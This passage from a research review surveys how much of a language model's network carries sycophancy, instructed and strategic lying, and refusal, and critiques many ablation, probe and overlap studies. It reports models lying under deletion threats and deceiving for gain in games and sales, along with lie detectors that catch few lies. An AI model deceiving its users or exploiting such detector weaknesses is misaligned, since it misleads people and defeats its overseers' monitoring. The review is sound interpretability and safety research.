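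Patching therefore ranks heads by how much of the opinion they carry. For ablation, Chen and colleagues ranked heads by the sum of the model's accuracy with the opinion and its accuracy without it, so the two rankings can differ. For example, zeroing head A might raise accuracy with the opinion by 30 points but lower accuracy without it by 20, while zeroing head B raises accuracy with the opinion by 20 points and doesn't change accuracy without it. Ablation would rank head B first, because its net gain is 20 points and head A's is 10, even if head A carries more of the opinion and ranks first under patching.

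Patching is better for finding where the opinion travels in the network, and ablation is better for finding which heads a developer could remove without too much damage. In Llama, zeroing the most effective head raised accuracy by 44 points when the prompt included the opinion, and zeroing any single head lowered accuracy by no more than 6 points when it didn't. In Mistral and Gemma, the largest gains were 16.0 and 17.8 points, and the largest losses were 4.9 and 5.3. These losses were measured on questions like those used to find the heads, so removing a head could still damage other abilities.

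### Fine-tuning a small part of the MLP layers

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used features from sparse autoencoders to choose which parts of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to retrain. They trained a probe to recognize sycophantic responses from the features, then translated its weights back into the coordinates of the vector that enters the MLP. The top coordinates that together held 20% of the total weight were 3.2% of the coordinates in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, but they are positions at which the MLP reads from and writes to the residual stream, so the percentages can't be compared with counts of MLP neurons.

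O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned only the weights attached to these coordinates, using examples of non-sycophantic answers. They tested the models on questions with one sycophantic and one neutral answer. In the 2B model, sycophantic choices fell from about 90% to 50% on questions about philosophy and language-processing research, but rose from 50% to 80% on questions about politics. In the 9B model, they fell from 99% to 61% on philosophy and to 83% on language processing, but rose from 74% to 86% on politics. Guessing would also give 50%, so the 2B model may have stopped telling the two answers apart on philosophy and language processing.

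The choice of coordinates may matter little. A probe trained on raw activations weighted the coordinates very differently, yet fine-tuning the ones it selected gave a similar pattern. The 2B model made sycophantic choices 50% of the time on language processing, 54% on philosophy and 86% on politics. The comparison included no randomly chosen coordinates, so the 3% result shows that training a small part of the network can change sycophancy scores, but not that sycophancy depends on that part. All the benchmarks measured sycophancy, so the effect on general ability is unknown.

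### Removing neurons and single weights

Using the same method they had applied to refusal, Liu and colleagues found 20 MLP neurons in Qwen3.5-2B that affect sycophancy. Ablating them reduced the number of questions on which the model gave in over several turns from 11 of 30 to none, although with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as 10%. Ablation also made the model worse at correcting mistakes within a single turn. Doubling the activations of ten of these neurons raised the rate of factual correction on 200 TruthfulQA questions from 52% to 88%. The neurons seem to be involved in second-guessing claims, whether the user's or the model's own.

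In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found a similar side effect with a much smaller intervention. They collected 512 examples in which a model gave in to a user's wrong suggestion or unsupported doubt, and used them to score every weight with the signed version of SNIP that Orgad and colleagues had applied to refusal. After excluding the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, they zeroed 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, choosing those whose removal should most reduce sycophantic responses.

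This pruning reduced sycophancy in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, including on a dataset and kinds of pressure that were not in the scoring examples. Scores for reading, factual knowledge and coding stayed close to those of the original models. But the pruned models became less likely to change their answers when an expert, a reference work or a tool contradicted them, even when the source was right.

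Shapira and colleagues then selected weights again, using only examples in which the model deferred to reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights had also been in the sycophancy selection. Two random selections of this size from billions of weights would share almost none. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Deferring to users and learning from reliable sources therefore seem to use some of the same weights.

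### Comparing modes of sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to play someone who agrees out of warmth, someone who flatters to win approval, or someone who gives in to avoid conflict. The model responded to 948 situations that pressured it to agree, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results. Probes separated the three modes perfectly, but they may have detected the different instructions rather than the modes themselves. When the situations alone induced the modes, the probes were still 96.7% accurate, but the situations were worded differently for each mode, so the probes may have detected the wording.

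Jain and colleagues zeroed each of the 96 heads in six layers and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed in each mode. They called a head selective for a mode if zeroing it changed the output more than 1.5 times as much in that mode as in the other two on average. They found 26 heads selective for warmth and none for flattery or conflict avoidance. Warmth may simply be the mode most sensitive to disruption, since zeroing any of six heads listed for one layer changed the output most in that mode.

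One head stood out under ablation but not on any of the six measures of attention and output strength. Zeroing it had 13 to 23 times the effect of replacing its output with an average. The head whose attention shifted most across the three modes hardly affected the output when removed, so attention patterns are an unreliable guide to which heads matter. The first head's high ratio mainly shows that an average can replace its output fairly well, though Jain and colleagues treat it as a sign that the head is specific to sycophancy. Better evidence of specificity is that zeroing the head affected warmth 2.34 times as much as the other modes.

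They also describe a group of heads as backups that can stand in for one another, because ablating them in pairs had less effect than the separate ablations added together. For one pair, the separate effects added up to 0.019 and the joint effect was 0.004. But ablating backups together should have more effect than the separate ablations added together, as it did in GPT-2 small. In this pair, at least one head must have had an effect of 0.0095 or more alone, so ablating the other as well undid over half of that damage. The two heads may have opposing effects.

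The three modes also overlap substantially, with cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.87 between their average shifts away from a neutral persona. Adding eight directions to the neutral activations reproduced 98% of the shift for flattery, but in every mode, removing 32 directions had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's whole output. Zeroing the ten most important heads together had 1.6% to 4.4% of that effect. A few directions can therefore induce a mode, even though the network can maintain it without them.

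### One mechanism or several, and at what cost

Sycophancy appears to use several mechanisms that share parts. The clearest separation is between deferring to a stated opinion and deferring to bare doubt, which patching shows depend on largely different heads. Shapira and colleagues used examples of both, so their 1,000 weights may combine two sets. They found no consistent evidence that the same weights control excessive praise of a user's work or validation of a user's moral views. The three modes that Jain and colleagues compared are less clearly separate, since they share most of their heads and a main direction.

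| Study | Set | What determined its size | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4 of 1,024 heads in Llama, 10 of 1,024 in Mistral, 20 of 672 in Gemma | How far patching more heads reduced sycophancy | Up to 6 points of accuracy from zeroing one head |
| O'Brien and colleagues | About 3% of MLP coordinates | A 20% share of the probe's weights | More sycophancy on politics |
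| Liu and colleagues | 20 neurons | Number chosen for ablation | Worse single-turn correction |
| Shapira and colleagues | 1,000 weights | Number chosen for pruning | Fewer justified changes of answer |

Only the head counts come from a published curve showing how sycophancy changes with set size. They suggest that 0.4% to 3% of heads carry most of the effect of a stated opinion in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The other sizes are upper bounds on the smallest part of the network that is enough to change the behavior.

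The main drawback of these interventions is that a model may stop accepting good corrections, which ordinary accuracy tests can miss. Deferring to users and accepting good corrections also go together in models that nobody has pruned. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source gave the right answer. Opus 5 would do better on a test of agreement with users alone, but that test would not show how often it rejected reliable corrections.

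## How much of a network do lying and deception use?

A model that agrees with a user's false claim may represent the claim as false internally, so sycophancy can come close to lying. But research on lying covers several behaviors, and a footprint found for one may not hold for another. The simplest is judging whether a statement is true. A hallucination is a false answer to a question that gives the model no reason to answer falsely. In instructed lying, the prompt tells the model to answer falsely. In strategic deception, misleading someone would help the model reach a goal, though nobody tells it to lie.

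Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, separate lying from hallucination with two probabilities:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth}), \qquad P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent}).$$

The second applies when the prompt tells the model to answer falsely or gives it an incentive to. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly under ordinary prompts and 4% when told to lie, so its hallucination rate is 5% and its lying rate is 96%. An intervention that ended lying would still leave about 5% false answers, so these experiments use the hallucination rate mainly as a floor and don't count the components that cause hallucination.

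### Directions that change true-or-false judgments

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the concept-cone search that Wollschläger and colleagues had developed for refusal to simple facts about cities, chemical elements and animals. Five models answered "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." They searched for directions that changed a model's answer to "Yes" on false statements when added and to "No" on true statements when ablated, with a penalty for changing responses to unrelated instructions. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong, averaged over directions sampled from each cone.

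| Model | One dimension | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

One direction was enough in every model. Yu and colleagues also tested cones with up to five dimensions, and in the three larger models, directions from these cones worked about as well. Many different directions are therefore effective, as with refusal.

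The experiment may not have isolated truth. The correct answer was "Yes" for every true statement and "No" for every false one, so a direction that only favored the word "Yes" could pass both tests. Asking whether a statement is false, which reverses the answers, would help distinguish such a direction from one that represents truth.

A truth direction may also change when a model lies. *Representations in Motion* (2026) measures how far the direction for factuality rotates between honest answers and instructed lies. If the rotation is large, a direction found using honest answers could be the wrong one to ablate during a lie.

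### Attention heads behind instructed lying

Huan and colleagues searched the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a set whose removal stops instructed lying. They used questions on which the model hallucinated less than 10% of the time but lied more than 90% of the time when told to. They zeroed heads one at a time, each time choosing the head whose removal reduced lying most, given those already zeroed. Zeroing 12 heads (1.2%) reduced lying to the hallucination rate.

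This greedy search can pick up some backup heads, because each step runs with the earlier heads already removed. It can also miss a smaller set whose members matter only in combination, so 12 is an upper bound.

Some of the 12 heads may only pass on the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues disrupted lying by stopping the formatting tokens just before the answer from attending to words such as "lie". Removing heads that carry this information would have much the same effect as deleting the word "lie" from the prompt. The footprint would then reflect instruction following, and it might leave out whatever a model uses to deceive without being told to.

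Huan and colleagues tested general ability only under steering, so we don't know how removing the heads affects it. Steering toward honesty raised the share of truthful answers to lying prompts from 20% to 60% and lowered accuracy on MMLU from 61.3% to 59.7%. They suspect that lying shares components with creative and hypothetical thinking, which MMLU hardly tests.

Pandey cites 2023 work that traced instructed lying to 46 attention heads in Llama-2-70B, or 0.9% of the model's heads. In the seven models Pandey studied, between 25% and 74% of the top heads for instructed lying were also top heads for sycophancy. Pandey set the number of top heads to the square root of each model's total, so these overlap figures don't measure how many heads either behavior uses.

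Pandey also traced connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B. Across 216 connections common to sycophancy, judging false statements and instructed lying, their effects on the three tasks correlated at 0.97 or higher. Choosing connections that all three tasks share probably raises this correlation. The experiments that zeroed heads measured sycophancy, so they don't show that lying depends on the shared heads.

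### Features that switch under deceptive instructions

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare honest and deceptive answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. The models labeled statements true or false under a neutral prompt, a prompt to be truthful, or a prompt to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. In Llama, the average feature strengths under the truthful and neutral prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive prompt changed the feature strengths much more, especially in the early-to-middle layers.

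For each layer, Long and colleagues then picked the two features whose average strength changed most between the truthful and deceptive prompts. Several of these features effectively switched on or off, being strongly active under one prompt and nearly inactive under the other. The paper describes them as flipping sign, but feature strengths in these dictionaries don't go below zero.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal tests, such as ablating the features to see whether the models would stop lying. They also chose to display two features per layer, so that number is not a finding. The features may respond to the wording of the prompt, since one prompt described the model as honest and the other as dishonest. Mistral-7B could help check this, because it still labeled 92% of simple statements correctly when told to deceive. A feature that switched in Mistral too would probably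 reflect the instruction rather than the lie, but the feature analysis covered only Llama and Gemma.

### Deception without an instruction to lie

*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) studied the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The researchers threatened it with deletion unless it lied about simple facts, and it lied at least 60% of the time in every category of fact. At each layer, they computed one direction from the difference between prompts with and without the threat. This method detected deception with 89% accuracy. When a milder prompt told the model it could choose to lie or be honest, it never lied, but steering along the directions raised the lying rate to 40%.

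The directions can therefore produce lies, but they may represent the threat as well as the deception. Because the milder prompt produced no lies, a detector that recognized only the threat could also have scored well. Wang and colleagues say they did not identify the components responsible.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for components in settings without threats or instructions to lie. Four reasoning models bluffed in a card game, guided someone through a maze, recommended investments, sold used cars or negotiated a job offer. In each setting, deception could benefit the model, and the computer could use hidden information to check whether it had occurred.

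To find where a model commits to deception, they kept the first $k$ sentences of its reasoning, sampled 50 continuations, and calculated

$$\hat p(k) = \frac{\text{number of deceptive continuations}}{50}.$$

A sentence counts as a commitment if this rate jumps by more than 0.3 from the previous sentence, for example from 0.2 to 0.7. Between 16% and 58% of deceptive traces contained such a jump, depending on the model.

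They then patched attention heads during the commitment sentence, using outputs from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. Using only the card game, they chose the smallest set of top-ranked heads that cut the deceptive sentence's average per-token probability by at least half. This took 8 heads in R1-Distill Llama-8B (0.8% of its heads), 32 in R1-Distill Qwen-7B (4.1%), 64 in R1-Distill Qwen-14B (3.3%) and 128 in GPT-OSS-20B (8.3%).

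The same heads also mattered in the other four settings, where patching them cut the probability by 31% to 77%. Random sets of equal size usually cut it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. This transfer is good evidence that the heads do more than handle the rules of a card game. The head counts are less exact. All four are powers of two, which suggests the search moved in coarse steps, and the rule for choosing a set of heads did not require the set to preserve other abilities.

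Halving each token's probability makes a ten-token sentence about a thousand times less likely, but the model can still deceive with different wording. In a small behavioral test on Qwen-7B, steering the selected heads during the first 50 tokens lowered the deception rate only from 63.0% to 51.9%. Merrill and Srivastava note that the model could commit to deception again once the steering stopped. They also labeled any move off the shortest path through the maze as deceptive, so some honest mistakes were counted as deception.

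### Knowledge and persona directions

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well single directions detect lies generated by four open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B). Most of the lies came from Liars' Bench, a public benchmark that treats the answers a model gives consistently when not under pressure as its beliefs, and counts a statement that contradicts them as a lie.

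To score a response, they averaged the residual stream at the model's middle layer over the response's tokens and took the component along a direction. They built two directions, both without labeled lies.

The persona direction comes from role-play. Each model played 12 deceptive roles and 13 honest ones, and the direction is the difference in means between the two groups. The knowledge direction comes from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details about real places. The researchers followed every question with the same scripted denial of knowledge and calculated

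$$v_{\text{know}} \propto \bar h_{\text{known}} - \bar h_{\text{unknowable}},$$

where each $\bar h$ is an average activation over the denial. The denial is false only after the known questions. Since its words never change, they cannot account for the difference, although the questions still differ in topic and form.

A third detector divides each of the two scores by its standard deviation on ordinary responses, then adds them. Al Zami and colleagues compared all three detectors with a linear probe trained at the same layer on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

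### Random directions as a baseline

Lies and honest answers in the same dataset often differ in topic and wording, so a random direction may separate them better than guessing by picking up those differences. Because guessing is too low a baseline, Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same responses and took the middle 95% of the results as a random band.

The band was very wide on one of Llama's datasets, in which lying mostly means denying knowledge of the answer to a hazardous question. The persona direction scored 0.912, below the band's upper end of 0.926. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge, which requires no activations, scored 0.916.

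To control for wording, they kept only lies and honest denials that used the same sentence. This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials for Llama. For Gemma, only the opening sentence matched, and there were just 34 lies. The table gives the AUROC for these responses and the average AUROC over each model's full datasets.

| Test | Detector | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
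| Same wording | Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.602 | 0.840 | 0.585 |
| | Persona direction | 0.721 | 0.518 | 0.760 | 0.624 |
| | Sum of the two | 0.787 | 0.598 | 0.840 | 0.611 |
| | Trained probe | 0.779 | 0.543 | 0.766 | 0.481 |
| | Top of the random band | 0.733 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.622 |
| Average over datasets | Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 0.546 | 0.775 | 0.515 |
| | Persona direction | 0.899 | 0.441 | 0.762 | 0.900 |
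| | Sum of the two | 0.906 | 0.533 | 0.804 | 0.847 |
| | Trained probe | 0.778 | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.783 |

With the wording fixed, the persona direction never clearly beat the random band, though a version built from fewer roles did in Mistral, scoring 0.784. The knowledge direction beat the band clearly in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma. In Llama, the trained probe did about as well as the knowledge direction. The knowledge direction may track whether the model knows the answer, but the lies and honest denials still respond to different questions.

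Averaged over full datasets, the sum of the persona and knowledge directions beat the trained probe in all four models, though both methods were near chance in Qwen. Nearly all the sum's lead in Llama came from one dataset about insider trading, where the probe ranked honest answers above lies. Adding the knowledge direction to the persona direction made no clear difference in Llama, helped in Qwen and Mistral, and hurt in Gemma.

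The sum also did worse than the probe on other lies. On a separate collection, it scored 0.960 for Llama and 0.625 for Gemma, compared with 0.971 and 0.932 for the probe. On eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, it averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30, while the probe averaged 0.784. Even on the benchmark, a cutoff that flagged 1% of honest answers caught only 38% of lies in Llama, 30% in Gemma, 23% in Mistral and 3% in Qwen.

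### Dependence and detectability

Al Zami and colleagues mostly tested whether lies can be detected, but they also ran a small steering test in which Llama played 27 roles that gave it a reason to hide an unfavorable fact. Adding the persona direction cut disclosure of the fact from 48% to 20%, while adding either of two random directions barely changed it. They think the persona direction has this effect through the speaking style of the deceptive roles. Subtracting the direction is a closer test of whether concealment depends on it. This raised disclosure from 48% to 61%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from 0 to 26 points.

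The sparse autoencoder features and the 89% detector for QwQ-32B also measure detectability, although steering showed that the QwQ directions can produce lies. Evidence of dependence comes from the truth directions, which change one-word judgments, and from the two searches for attention heads. Out of 1,024 heads in each model, the searches found 12 for instructed lying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 8 for strategic deception in R1-Distill Llama-8B. But the first set reduced lying to the hallucination rate, while the second only had to halve the per-token probability of a particular sentence. The similar counts also aren't evidence that the two behaviors use the same heads.

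## Do different datasets and methods find the same safety region?

Most of the footprints above come from a single set of harmful requests. If refusal occupies a definite part of a network, a different set should lead researchers to the same part. Li and colleagues, who found that refusal weights shift with the scoring data, say a safety region has convergent identifiability if it stays the same whichever dataset researchers use to find it. Earlier work had mostly checked that changing a region changes how safely the model behaves and leaves its other abilities intact.

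### Four methods and ten datasets

In February 2026, Li and colleagues tested published methods for four kinds of unit. For single weights, they used the SNIP and Wanda scores and took the top 1% to 9% of weights in each matrix. For neurons, they used SafeNeuron, which defines a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix. It scores each neuron by how much removing it changes the model's internal representation, and keeps those ranked near the top on every harmful request in the dataset. For LoRA weights, they used NLSR, which trains an adapter to make the model safer, reduces the adapter's rank, and keeps the largest 20% of its entries. For whole layers, they used SafeLayer, which looks for a block of consecutive layers in the middle of the network.

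They ran the first three methods on ten datasets each. One was the dataset from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples of the same size (128 to 2,000 examples) from a public collection of harmful questions. Every dataset mixed many types of harm. If $S_i$ is the set of units found with dataset $i$, the overlap of all ten is the intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_{10}|}{|S_1\cup S_2\cup\dots\cup S_{10}|}.$$

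The formula divides the number of weights that all ten datasets select by the number that at least one selects. With two datasets, this ratio is the Jaccard index. The table gives the range over three or four models with 7 to 13 billion weights each.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | After removing utility units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
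| SafeNeuron | Row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama and Qwen | LoRA weight | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | LoRA weight | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Mistral's very low overlap may come partly from LoRA itself. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so two training runs can produce different adapter weights but make the same change to the model.

For the last column, Li and colleagues subtracted the units that matter for ordinary instructions, as Wei and colleagues had done. With the top 1% of SNIP weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, subtracting the top 2% of utility weights lowered the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. Subtracting the same set $U$ from every region removes it from both the intersection and the union:

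$$\mathrm{IoU}' = \frac{|(S_1\cap\dots\cap S_{10}) - U|}{|(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{10}) - U|}.$$

Removing $U$ would not change the overlap if $U$ contained the same share of the weights common to all ten datasets as of the other weights in the union. The drop therefore means that the common weights are more likely than the others to matter for ordinary tasks too. For example, suppose the union has 100 weights and 29 of them are common, so the overlap is 0.29. If $U$ contains 20 of those 29 and 30 of the other 71, removing it leaves 50 weights, of which 9 are common, and the overlap falls to 0.18.

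### How much overlap would a single region produce?

Li and colleagues write that the overlap should ideally be exactly 1, but the overlap of ten sets can be much lower even if every dataset points to the same region. Suppose each dataset independently recovers 90% of one true region and nothing else. The chance that all ten recover a given weight in that region is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, and almost every weight in the region appears in at least one set, so the ten-way overlap is about 0.35.

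Methods that always select a fixed number of weights would also fill the missing tenth with wrong weights. If no two datasets pick the same wrong weights, the union doubles and the overlap falls to 0.17. For comparison, two random sets that each contain 1% of the weights share 0.01% of them and together cover 1.99%, so their overlap is 0.005.

| What each set contains | Overlap of two sets | Overlap of ten sets |
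|---|---|---|
| 90% of one true region | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 90% of one true region, plus wrong weights in place of the rest | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| A random 1% of all weights | 0.005 | about $10^{-19}$ |

Under the simplest assumption (first row), an overlap of 0.28 means that each dataset recovers 88% of a common region, and an overlap of 0.72 means that each recovers 97%. The measured overlaps are therefore evidence against a region with a precise boundary, but they don't show that there is no region.

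Random sets may be too weak a baseline, though, because large weights tend to score high under SNIP and Wanda on any text. A stricter baseline would be the overlap among ten regions found with ordinary, harmless datasets. Still, comparing overlap with chance is more informative than comparing it with zero. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares the neurons that an older language model uses to recognize text from different AI systems. The average overlap between two sets was only 0.073, but that is about 24 times the overlap expected by chance.

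The calculation also helps to explain why a result in *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Li and colleagues. *NeST* used linear probes to select MLP neurons that distinguish harmful from benign prompts. Across ten models, the neurons found with two harmful datasets overlapped by 90.2% on average. Two sets that each recover 95% of one region overlap by about 90%, but ten such sets would overlap by only 60%, which is within the range Li and colleagues found for SafeNeuron before they removed the utility units.

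Behrouzi and colleagues also repeated the selection with the same data but a different random seed for the probe. The average overlap fell to 76.8%, so two regions can differ substantially even with the same data. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to redundant neurons and neurons near the selection threshold. The overlap between different datasets was higher, but it may be inflated because both runs used the same benign prompts. The neurons also came from a probe, so finding the same ones repeatedly is not evidence about what refusal depends on.

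### The disagreement follows the data

Li and colleagues added datasets in two different orders, using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after subtracting the utility neurons. When they started with the original dataset and added the nine samples one at a time, the last sample lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, which looks like convergence. When they started with the samples and added the original dataset last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%. If datasets missed parts of a region at random, the tenth dataset would lower the overlap by the same amount in either order, which would be 10% at 90% recovery.

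The nine samples came from the same collection and were nearly identical in average meaning, while the original dataset differed slightly. The original dataset's overlap with each sample was at least 0.10 lower than the overlap between any two samples, so the disagreement is partly systematic. The ten-way test is also lenient in one respect, because the nine samples are so similar. Ten unrelated datasets might agree even less.

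Li and colleagues then built datasets with one type of harm each, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning tended to give more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations come from only five types of harm, or ten pairs, so some could be due to chance. With twelve types of harm, SafeNeuron gave correlations of 0.12 to 0.28. Orgad and colleagues studied the weights behind harmful answers rather than refusals, and found more overlap between types of harm than between harm and trivia.

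These results rule out the claim that the three methods recover one exact set of units regardless of which harmful data researchers use, but the different sets may still serve the same function. As the OR gate example showed, two sets can both be correct and share no units. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons may compensate when one region is frozen, or that the region may have no exact boundary. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could prune each of the ten regions, and separately the part common to all ten, and compare which refusals disappear.

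### The layer-level result did not replicate

SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first held up. That stage compares the model's internal vectors for pairs of benign questions with those for pairs of one benign and one harmful question. The two kinds of pairs look alike in the early layers and separate in the middle layers, after which the gap levels off. Li and colleagues found this pattern with all ten harmful datasets in all four models they tested.

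The later stage is supposed to find the exact boundaries of the safety layers. Researchers multiply the weights in a block of layers by a constant, extend the block one layer at a time, and count how often the model refuses benign questions that sound harmful. The count should be highest when the block covers exactly the safety layers, or lowest if the constant is below 1.

The code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues wrote two versions, one based on keywords and one that used GPT-4 as a judge. Neither reproduced the published count for the unmodified Llama 2 model. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater, so poor judging is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Li and colleagues then repeated the search with two more sets of benign questions. In Llama 2, the new sets gave several peaks at widely separated layers instead of one, and different sets gave peaks at different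 layers. In Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, they found no minimum with the new sets.

The consistent stage shows where harmful and benign requests become distinguishable by decoding. Only the stage that failed intervened on the layers.

### Weights may be the wrong coordinates

A list of individual weights can describe a behavior's location badly even when that location is exact. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of 1,000 inputs to a neuron, each with a weight of about the same size. All 1,000 weights matter almost equally, so tiny differences between datasets decide which ten rank in the top 1%. Ten datasets could then select ten nearly unrelated sets of weights, even though refusal depends on the same sum in each. If the coordinates were rotated so that the sum was one of the axes, a single number would describe what refusal depends on.

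Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, tested a rotation of this kind. They recorded the inputs to each weight matrix $W$ during refusals and found the directions $U$ along which those inputs were strongest. They then rewrote the matrix as

$$\widetilde W = WU.$$

This only changes the coordinates, because multiplying by $U^\top$ restores $W$. They scored each entry of $\widetilde W$ by its gradient on refusals, froze the top 10%, and fine-tuned the rest on an ordinary task. The table gives Llama-2-7B's average score over direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, where lower is safer.

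| Frozen during fine-tuning | Attack score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.84 |
| 10% of original weights | 33.95 |
| 30% of original weights | 21.44 |
| 50% of original weights | 18.43 |
| 10% of rotated coefficients | 14.67 |

Freezing a tenth of the rotated coefficients protected refusal better than freezing half of the original weights, which fits the idea that safety is more concentrated in the rotated coordinates. However, the rotated axes follow the strongest inputs, so freezing coefficients along them may also restrict all learning more than freezing the same number of original weights. Kim and colleagues report that freezing rotated coefficients gives a better trade-off between task performance and safety than methods that use the original weights, which suggests that a general restriction on learning is not the whole explanation.

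### Do the directions of alignment training carry safety?

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety region made of directions instead of single weights. They took the difference between the weights of a base model and its aligned version, $\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$, and extracted its strongest directions. They also fine-tuned the base models on safe answers to harmful questions and used the resulting weight change, $\Delta_S$, as a second candidate. For either change, $P_k = U_kU_k^\top$ projects onto the $k$ strongest directions, which are the columns of $U_k$.

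They next fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers. For each resulting update $\Delta_T$, they measured how much of its energy lay in the candidate subspace:

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\lVert P_k\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}.$$

If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful updates should have a larger share of their energy in it than math updates do. Repeating the measurement with two controls tested for effects that any subspace would have. One control used randomly chosen directions from the same alignment change, and the other used the strongest directions of a random matrix.

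The energy kept in a subspace grew in proportion to its number of directions, at the same rate for math and harmful updates and for all three types of subspace. By this measure, the alignment directions were no different from random ones.

Their effect on behavior was different. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update inside a subspace, added it back to the aligned model, and measured the model's math accuracy and the harmfulness of its answers, which another model scored from 1 to 5. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the change from full fine-tuning remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. The control columns use whichever random subspace kept more of that change.

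| Model | Math gain, alignment directions | Math gain, control | Harmfulness gain, alignment directions | Harmfulness gain, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally, which describes the two smallest models well. In the three larger models, the directions had a clear advantage for harmfulness but little or none for math. The math figures for those models are imprecise because fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 7 to 11 points and the published scores are rounded to the nearest point. Still, the scores are consistent with these directions mattering somewhat more for safety than for math.

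The deletion test described earlier showed no sign of such a preference. With 20% harmful answers in the fine-tuning data, removing the alignment directions lowered math accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. In two Qwen models, MMLU accuracy and refusals of benign questions stayed nearly constant throughout, so neither general damage nor over-refusal explains the harmfulness scores. Projecting one layer at a time did not separate math from harmfulness either.

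### Harmful and safety updates are not the closest pair

A safety subspace could exist outside the strongest alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other. Training a model to be safe and training it to be harmful change the same behavior in opposite ways, so if safety has its own directions, both updates should lie along them.

For each update they kept enough directions to cover a chosen share of its energy, then calculated the overlap with the subspace similarity that Wei and colleagues had used, under the name Mode Subspace Overlap. For random subspaces with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, the expected value is

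$$\frac{\max(k_1,k_2)}{d}.$$

With 100 and 200 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.05.

All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The most similar pair was the math and harmful updates in the aligned models, and the math and safety updates in the models that Ponkshe and colleagues had tuned for safety themselves. The harmful update and the alignment or safety update were never the most similar pair. A Llama model that they trained for safety with DPO showed the same pattern.

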